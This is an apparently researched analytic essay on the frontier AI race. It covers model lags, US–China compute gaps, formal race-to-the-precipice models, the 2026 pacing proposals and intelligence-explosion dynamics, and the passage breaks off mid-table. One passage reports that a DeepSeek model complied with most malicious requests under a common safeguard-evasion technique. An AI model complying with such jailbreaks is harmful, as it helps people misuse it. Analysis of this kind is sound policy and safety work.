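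AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in December and found it comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has roughly held since July.

None of these comparisons isolates the spread of a new method. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closest. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one lab made an advance and jumped ahead, and then others worked out what it had done. The time open models took to match the first closed model of an era roughly halved from each era to the next. However, three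 eras provide only two halvings, and Cloutier and colleagues chose a different set of benchmarks for each era. The leaders also keep improving while others catch up with their first attempt, so the lag behind the best model may hardly change even if each breakthrough is copied faster.

### The lag between the United States and China

Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures that Ostrovsky reported in January 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that in October Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, which is his judgement rather than a measurement.

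Like Wang's estimate, both are shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received about 72% of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 and China about 10%. That is a ratio of seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one and considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. A developer with a ninth of the leader's compute should be 11 months behind if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and 19 months behind if it improves fourfold.

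The same formula can also convert a lag into a compute gap. A lag of six or seven months implies a three- or fourfold gap at the faster rate of improvement and about a twofold gap at the slower one. If the real gap is seven- to ninefold, Chinese developers are making up the remaining factor of 2 to 4.5 in some other way.

By Ho's estimate, distillation could account for a factor of that size. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the work on access and performance effects, told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation. National compute totals may also exaggerate the gap between individual developers, especially since American companies have more customers to serve. Benchmarks could also understate the performance gap. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that he is surprised the best closed models haven't pulled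 further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. He also finds closed models more robust and more useful in general than open models with similar scores.

Ho thinks the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too, and he doesn't expect it to narrow much in the next two or three years. The capability gap could widen if American companies' new data centres outgrow what China can build or rent. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said it may already be widening.

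### Two discoveries made twice

The distance between the leading American labs is harder to measure because their best models aren't public, but two coincidences in late 2026 give some indication. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT must take exponential time. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. According to Anthropic's own paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, so Anthropic can't have been following OpenAI's announcement. In December, the two companies said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

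The coincidences suggest that the two companies' private models were within months of each other. If either company had been a year ahead, it would probably have made at least one of these discoveries long before its rival. This evidence is useful because Raschka's method can't be applied to private models.

The October case is stronger evidence than the December one, because in December the companies agreed on a common announcement date, which is little evidence of when each made its discovery. Even in October, OpenAI's model may have found its refutation some time before the company released it. Two matches are also a small and selected sample, since people notice when two companies make the same discovery and overlook the cases where only one does. Neither case shows that Google or any other company is at the same level.

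The matches are much weaker evidence about training methods. One company could have used ten times the compute, and the other a secret method with the same effect, and outsiders would still see two similar refutations. A method that one of them was still testing on small models would not have shown up in the results.

Mathematicians could improve on OpenAI's refutation quickly because they could read the whole argument. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. But nobody can tell from a proof how a company trained the model that found it. Rivals who want the training method have to hire someone who knows it, steal it or work it out themselves.

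## How developers compete when being first matters

How long a developer can keep a training method to itself affects what it should spend money on. If rivals will have something similar within months, hardware gives a longer-lasting advantage, because a large data center campus takes one to two years to build. The developer should therefore order chips before it has a method that needs them. If it can keep the method for years, it gains more by paying researchers to stay and telling outsiders nothing. Nobody knows in advance how fast a method will leak, so the leading developers do both.

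### Ordering hardware early

Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026 lists about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 22 years of spending at the third quarter's rate of $9.9 billion. The minimum payments in its cloud contracts make it hard for Anthropic to back out if demand slows.

Ordering too late is also expensive, as Anthropic's short-term contracts show. Rivals can't use chips that one developer has reserved, so each developer has a reason to order more than it is sure to need. If they all do this, they spend far more and may end up with the same shares as before.

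Owning hardware also protects a company against missing the next idea, because the hardware is useful no matter who has the idea. Microsoft and Amazon seem to rely on this. Both have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they gain whichever is ahead. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that both companies' chief executives have said they are comfortable with others leading. He adds that this is easy to say for a company that isn't at the frontier, and that both still have teams trying to get there.

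### What developers publish, keep and give away

When Bostrom wrote about openness in 2016, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He thought companies had selfish reasons to allow it, because the best young researchers want a public reputation and a company that does its own research is better at absorbing other people's. Those reasons still exist, but OpenAI and Anthropic now sell products worth billions and reveal little about how they train them. High salaries may partly compensate researchers for publishing less.

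Followers have more reason to give their models away, because other companies can then serve customers that the followers don't have enough chips to serve. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, said that Chinese labs seemed to be moving from open release to keeping their best models proprietary. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 openly, and Moonshot has done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any such shift is incomplete.

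Leading developers sometimes withhold a finished model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. According to Parekh, Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The stated reason is safety, but withholding a model also helps its developer compete, because rivals without access can't distil it and the developer can still use it for research. Outsiders can't tell from this behaviour alone which motive matters more.

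*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for rivals, presumably the United States and China, to work together on safety research.

### Why a close race makes it hard to pause

Some of the work needed to control an advanced AI may be impossible until the AI exists. Bostrom gives the example of a control system that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but if the lead is only a month, a less careful competitor would overtake it.

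The more rivals there are close behind, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. Suppose that each of n close rivals has an independent 10% chance of being willing to do so. The chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.9^n

or 27% with three rivals and 65% with ten. A large group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

A safety measure can also reduce the AI's performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer that accepted this handicap could lose a close race, but one with a large enough lead could use the slower AI until somebody found a safeguard that slowed it less.

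Having more compute helps more with some safety measures than with others. A developer with ten times its rival's compute could accept a safeguard that makes each copy of its AI use ten times as much compute, and still run as many copies as its rival. The extra chips would do much less to shorten six months of testing in which each step depends on the last, so the developer would need a lead in time to finish that testing without falling behind.

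### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, put this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest value of

c − s

finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

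Suppose first that everybody knows everybody's ability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to go just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays whenever s is above Δ/e, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e

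If complete safety work takes three months and e is 1, a leader that is one month ahead can do only a third of the work, and the chance of disaster is two in three. If e is 0.5, the same leader can do two thirds of the work. A leader that is three months ahead can do all of the work in either case.

The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows only its own ability, and in the other, nobody knows even that. With n teams, the safety levels are then

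s = c/(ne − e + 1) if each team knows its own ability

s = μ/(ne) if no team knows any

and in both cases s can't go above 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 4, which means that differences in ability can be up to four times as large as the advantage from dropping all safety work.

| Teams | No abilities known | Own ability known | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
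| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

*Racing to the precipice* models a race in which more teams mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average risk also rises when the teams' abilities become public, which the abstract describes as surprising. This happens because a team that knows it has a big lead can reduce the risk only to zero, while two teams that know they are almost level push it close to 100%.

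Adding a team can lower the risk. If e is only 0.1, μ is 2 and each team knows only its own ability, a third team cuts the risk from 10% to about 5%. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team can take more precautions and still win.

### Developers with very unequal compute

The assumption that ability is fixed suits compute fairly well, because nobody can build a new campus in the last months of a race. The assumption that ability is drawn at random suits it badly, because a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute doesn't have an equal chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that the model gives each firm an equal chance once we average over abilities.

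The version with public abilities suits unequal developers better because its formula applies to any gap between them. Only the leader's advantage over the runner-up matters in that version, so adding teams far behind would change nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though very few organisations have the hardware to be near the front. But the companies at the front appear to be close to one another, so their huge advantage in compute over everyone else gives them little room to be careful when competing with each other.

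The race in the model also ends when the first AI is built, but a follower could cause a disaster later with a weaker AI that anyone can download.

Safety can slow a developer down, but it may also help it compete. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that some recruits joined the company because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety helps developers recruit staff, and competition sometimes encourages safety. He also admits that this strategy involves a conflict, because Anthropic has more influence on other developers when it leads, but its lead speeds up the whole field.

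There is some evidence that developers who are behind skimp on safety. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The company also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But different laws and priorities could also explain these findings, and Anthropic competes with these labs.

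Two papers from 2026 study repeated choices instead of a single one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes a simple game in which each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. The table gives the payoff to the developer choosing the row.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
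|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Both developers end up unsafe if p is below 51.5% and safe if it is above 92.1%. In between, each does best by copying the other, so both outcomes are stable. The game leaves out harm to bystanders, since a careful developer gets 5.4 whether or not its rival has a disaster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where two firms can choose any speed, from a full stop to a full race, at every moment. When the danger is moderate, racing and slowing down are both equilibria. Patience and faster progress in safety research both favour slowing down. But even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, racing remains an equilibrium.

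If real developers are in this middle range, each would slow down as long as it trusted the others to do the same. An agreement to slow down could then work without anyone acting against their own interests, if everyone can check that the others are keeping to it.

### The case against a wide lead

A wide lead would give the leader time for safety work but could also give it too much power. Bostrom accepts that a close race makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He quotes Elon Musk, who gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI.

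Bostrom is less convinced that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. Humans might lose control of all of them, especially if developers had copied the same flawed design. He also thinks a few powerful developers could agree on limits more easily than many could.

A company's ability to pause depends on whether it holds the lead itself or shares in a national one. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly because it thinks a close race would discourage safety work. American companies could still be competing closely with each other behind such a lead, and none of them could pause alone without losing its place. A single company with a two-year lead could pause when it chose, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that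 the company asking everyone to slow down is the one in the lead.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The letter describes the problem in Bostrom's terms, with each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they don't ask for a slowdown itself.

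Some developers slowed down anyway. OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing development of some models while it worked on safety problems. Siegler lists other explanations that cynics might give, including that OpenAI wanted to cut spending before going public or was short of compute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary measures were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

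In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on September 12 that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies coordinate on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed.

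*AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the labs were the frontier and should stop pretending they needed permission. One company can slow down without permission, but the companies fear doing so while their rivals don't. In the game above, a developer that is careful while its rival isn't gets the worst score unless disaster is nearly certain. Amodei also warned that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

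The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. On November 30, Amodei outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training or releases. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact on human control.

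Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but startups can't. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 0.4% of OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024 but 14% of a budget the size of MiniMax's. But Parekh reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most startups and the small custom models that worry Sacks. The rules would still burden a challenger with a good model and little money.

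The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because a leader interested only in protecting its position would be unlikely to suggest it. It most disadvantages the developer whose new model is furthest ahead, while a follower whose model doesn't advance the frontier might not have to wait at all.

### How the wait compares with current leads

A 90-day wait doesn't set a developer back by 90 days, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research r times as fast, a wait of W days costs

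W × (1 − 1/r)

With r = 1.5, a developer that waits 90 days loses 30 days, and one that waits 60 days loses 20. The losses add up over several generations of models.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. By the same formula, this sets it back less than five days per model. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race. Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

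In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate what these measures would achieve. The estimates are medians of wide distributions.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every model improvement from January 2027 | about 2 months until AI can do all AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
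| 14 days, kept up throughout | 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low, but it still shows how little a pause in training does if research continues.

Amodei considers six weeks a lot, according to Parekh, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If only one American company adopted the 60-to-90-day wait, the delays could erase its lead over the next company within a few generations of models. If all of them adopted it, their order would change less, but a six-month lead over China would shrink to about four months unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

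Bostrom's claim that a close race can make pausing impossible is therefore a little too strong for 2026. Companies in a close race did slow down voluntarily, but only by amounts that hardly affected their position. Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one its chief executive recommends. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the dangerous level, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

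In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. That is two to four times as long as the present American lead over China. Anthropic hopes tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation would secure a lead of about that length. Without such a lead, American developers could take that much time only if China slowed down too, or if they were willing to fall behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

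## What changes when AI does the research

AI now does a growing part of developers' research, which is why Amodei proposes a wait before new models help build later ones. Until recently, a developer could use its chips to run experiments and train models, but it had to hire people to do the research. If programs do the research, a developer with more chips can also run more researchers, and a fixed advantage in hardware could become a growing advantage in methods.

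### The loop and where compute enters it

Better models do more research, which yields new methods for making still better models. If this loop compresses years of progress into months without new hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

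The loop needs compute both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert will take no more compute to run than today's models.

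Each researcher could run far fewer experiments. Suppose the same company also had 850,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, half of what OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2025. With 4,000 human researchers, each would have about 210 chips and could finish a test of 10^21 FLOP in five hours. With 20 million AI researchers, every 24 would share one chip, and each researcher could run such a test about once every three years.

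Companies have published almost nothing about how they divide compute between these two uses, but they can probably change the split quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the compute for one kind of training on Astra fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models.

### What r measures

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends largely on a quantity called r:

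r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute for the same capability. Doubling the research inputs eventually yields 1.4 doublings of efficiency if r is 1.4, and 0.7 of a doubling if r is 0.7.

The threshold is 1 because of what happens after full automation. Most models of the loop assume that doubling efficiency also doubles the effective number of AI researchers. If those extra researchers then produce more than one further doubling, each round is bigger than the last. Chan and colleagues write this as

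dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. In this model r is λ/β. When E grows in proportion to A, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table sets β to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace.

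| r | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 3.8 years | 4.5 months |
| 1.4 | 17 months | 11 days |
| 1.9 | 10 months | half a day |

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates r for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide (one runs from 0.38 to 2.7), and only one of the three lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that, if nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60% that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

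The answer also depends on the estimate of past efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and research inputs have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. With the same growth in inputs, r is 2.1 if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and 0.83 if it improves 2.5-fold, as the MIT study suggests for large pretraining runs.

A single number also combines two kinds of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates improvements that let AI do more kinds of research task from improvements that get more work out of each chip on tasks AI can already do. An explosion needs both. Cheap AI labour is of limited use if people still have to do a tenth of the work, and an AI that can do everything helps little if the developer can afford only a few copies. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's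 simulations. Capability has probably been improving fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency is close to the borderline.

The later rows of the table also run into time limits. With r at 1.4, the third doubling would take 2.6 months, but a large training run can take three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if each round of the loop takes a fixed time, progress can keep speeding up but can't become infinitely fast within a finite time, however quickly the improvements grow. A developer could shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, but nobody knows how much progress that would produce. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of AI researchers may be limited by how well they can divide up work and combine the results. Sandberg made a similar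 point about human researchers in 2010.

### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop

A developer can start another copy of an AI researcher in moments, but it can't add hardware for experiments nearly as fast. If each new idea needs a large experiment, the extra copies will soon be waiting for hardware.

How serious this is depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining two inputs. If both have equal weight, it is

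effort = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute and L is research labour. The table shows what happens to research effort if compute stays at 1 while labour grows.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as research advances, in which case human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible. When σ is above 1, an explosion is possible if r is high enough.

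The estimate of σ comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace people with chips, it should use many more chips per person in response. The companies did, which gave an estimate of 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher.

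Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's full training runs, rather than just a quantity of compute. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

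So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If the more optimistic version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed σ completely, which is a statistical reason to doubt that version. The pessimistic version, however, relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments each company could run, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

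People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and that AI might learn to do this better. They add that researchers can test some improvements, such as faster software for running a model, without a large training run. More efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, although this doesn't help if every experiment has to match the largest runs, because those runs would use the more efficient methods too.

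AI could also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at this skill, often called research taste, and finds that better taste produces more progress per unit of experiment compute. Its calculations suggest that the gain could make the loop self-sustaining if AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to humans. If humans still receive a third of the spending, the loop is self-sustaining only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of it. Today's companies are probably past that point, since salaries were roughly a third of development costs in one estimate and most of their research compute goes to experiments. The calculation also assumes that taste improves as fast in real research as it does on the test.

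One experiment suggests that extra AI labour soon stops producing good ideas. METR paid for agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the same kind of task as the contest that produced Muon. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

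Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes a middle position. He guesses that cutting a developer's compute to a fifth would slow its algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if it kept the same human researchers. If AI did all the research, he thinks the factor would be about 3.5, because the developer could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. In his rough formula, progress with human researchers varies with the square root of compute, and 5^0.5 is 2.2. With AI researchers, the exponent rises by 0.25 to account for the lost labour, and 5^0.75 is 3.3, which he rounds up to 3.5. The increase in the exponent is fairly small because many researchers working in parallel are less useful than a few who think faster.

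### How scale-dependent methods inflate r

Most estimates of r come from years in which training runs kept getting larger. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* why this can make r look too high. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If researchers find it while runs are small and measure its effect after runs have become much larger, they will record a fourfold gain. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware would barely grow between the discovery and the measurement, so most of that gain would never appear.

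To correct this, Davidson would test the new methods with the old amount of compute. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The usual calculation divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25, which gives a gain of about 3.3. Davidson would instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

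Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, it would fall by about a quarter in this example. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, since AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves compute little time to grow between measurements. In the example, if the year's improvements came evenly and the company measured them every three months, r would fall by only about 7%.

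That depends on a guess about what companies do internally, and it doesn't help with estimates that outsiders make from many years of published models. Forethought used the MIT results to show how large the effect on those estimates could be. Between 2017 and 2025, new methods improved efficiency 21,400-fold if compute grew as it did, but only 155-fold if it had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed, the doubling time for efficiency rises from about seven months to about 13, which would halve r.

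| How the gain is measured | Change in r | An r of 1.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months (Davidson's invented numbers) | −7% | 1.3 |
| Once a year (Davidson's invented numbers) | −24% | 1.1 |
| Over 2017–2025, with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP | −49% | 0.7 |

The last row is an extreme case, because 10^18 FLOP is tiny by current standards and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. But Forethought also argues that larger runs may make it possible to find methods that nobody could have noticed before, so an explosion that began with today's hardware, or much more, might find better methods than the historical record suggests.

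### Usage and measured acceleration

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of AI's part in its own research. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), until June OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

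These figures measure usage, since an agent-workday is eight hours of running time regardless of what the agent achieves. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any earlier month since January 2025, but its compute had also grown a lot. The company warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers, and that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

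Other figures measure finished work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In an outside analysis of the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI found that contributors added work it rated as very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better methods, especially if experiments are the bottleneck.

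In surveys, technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with the company's Mythos Preview model. Even if the second figure is right, how much a gain that large speeds up overall progress is disputed. Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times as large to double the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making researchers five times as fast would probably be enough. If progress follows a simple power law, a fourfold gain in labour makes it 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times by Redwood's. In effect, the two organisations disagree about how far labour can replace compute.

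Cunningham and colleagues used the Anthropic survey to check whether the loop already sustains itself. Their condition is

r × g × 6.5 > 1

where g is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The 6.5 is the number of points that models gain when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. With r at 1, each point has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain in productivity works out at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

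Their conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop would already have passed it. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, that works out to 4% per point, which is below either threshold.

The capabilities of finished models are the most direct evidence of acceleration, but they don't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That was well before agents did much research, and it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Anthropic found a steeper trend in its own models in 2026, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if the new trend is assumed to begin with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if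 it begins with the next model, Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends on a jump over just two months, which a single good idea could have produced.

### When the loop would widen the gap

A company with few chips can now partly make up for the shortage by hiring good researchers, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done. Once AI does the research, the number of researchers also depends on chips, so hiring helps much less. Greenblatt's guesses imply that the speed of progress scales with compute to the power 0.43 when humans do the research and 0.78 when AI does. A leader with ten times the compute of an equally well-staffed rival would therefore go from progressing 2.7 times as fast as the rival to six times as fast. The gap would widen in this way even if r were below 1 and the loop soon faded.

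In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, by contrast, research speed depends on how many experiments of nearly full size a developer can run. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips that trains models a tenth as large can run as many of these experiments as the leader. Its methods would improve as fast, so the gap would stay tenfold. But it would be finding methods that work at its own scale, which may not be the best ones for larger runs.

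If Greenblatt is closer to the truth, the eventual size of the gap depends on r and on copying. If two developers start with the same methods, automate their research on the same day and share nothing afterwards, the smaller one follows the leader's path at a sixth of the speed. The table shows how much more efficient the leader's methods would become, again assuming that β is 1 and that the leader's first doubling takes 4.5 months. The leader would have this advantage in addition to its tenfold advantage in hardware.

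| r | Leader's advantage after 12 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.6-fold | 4.5-fold |
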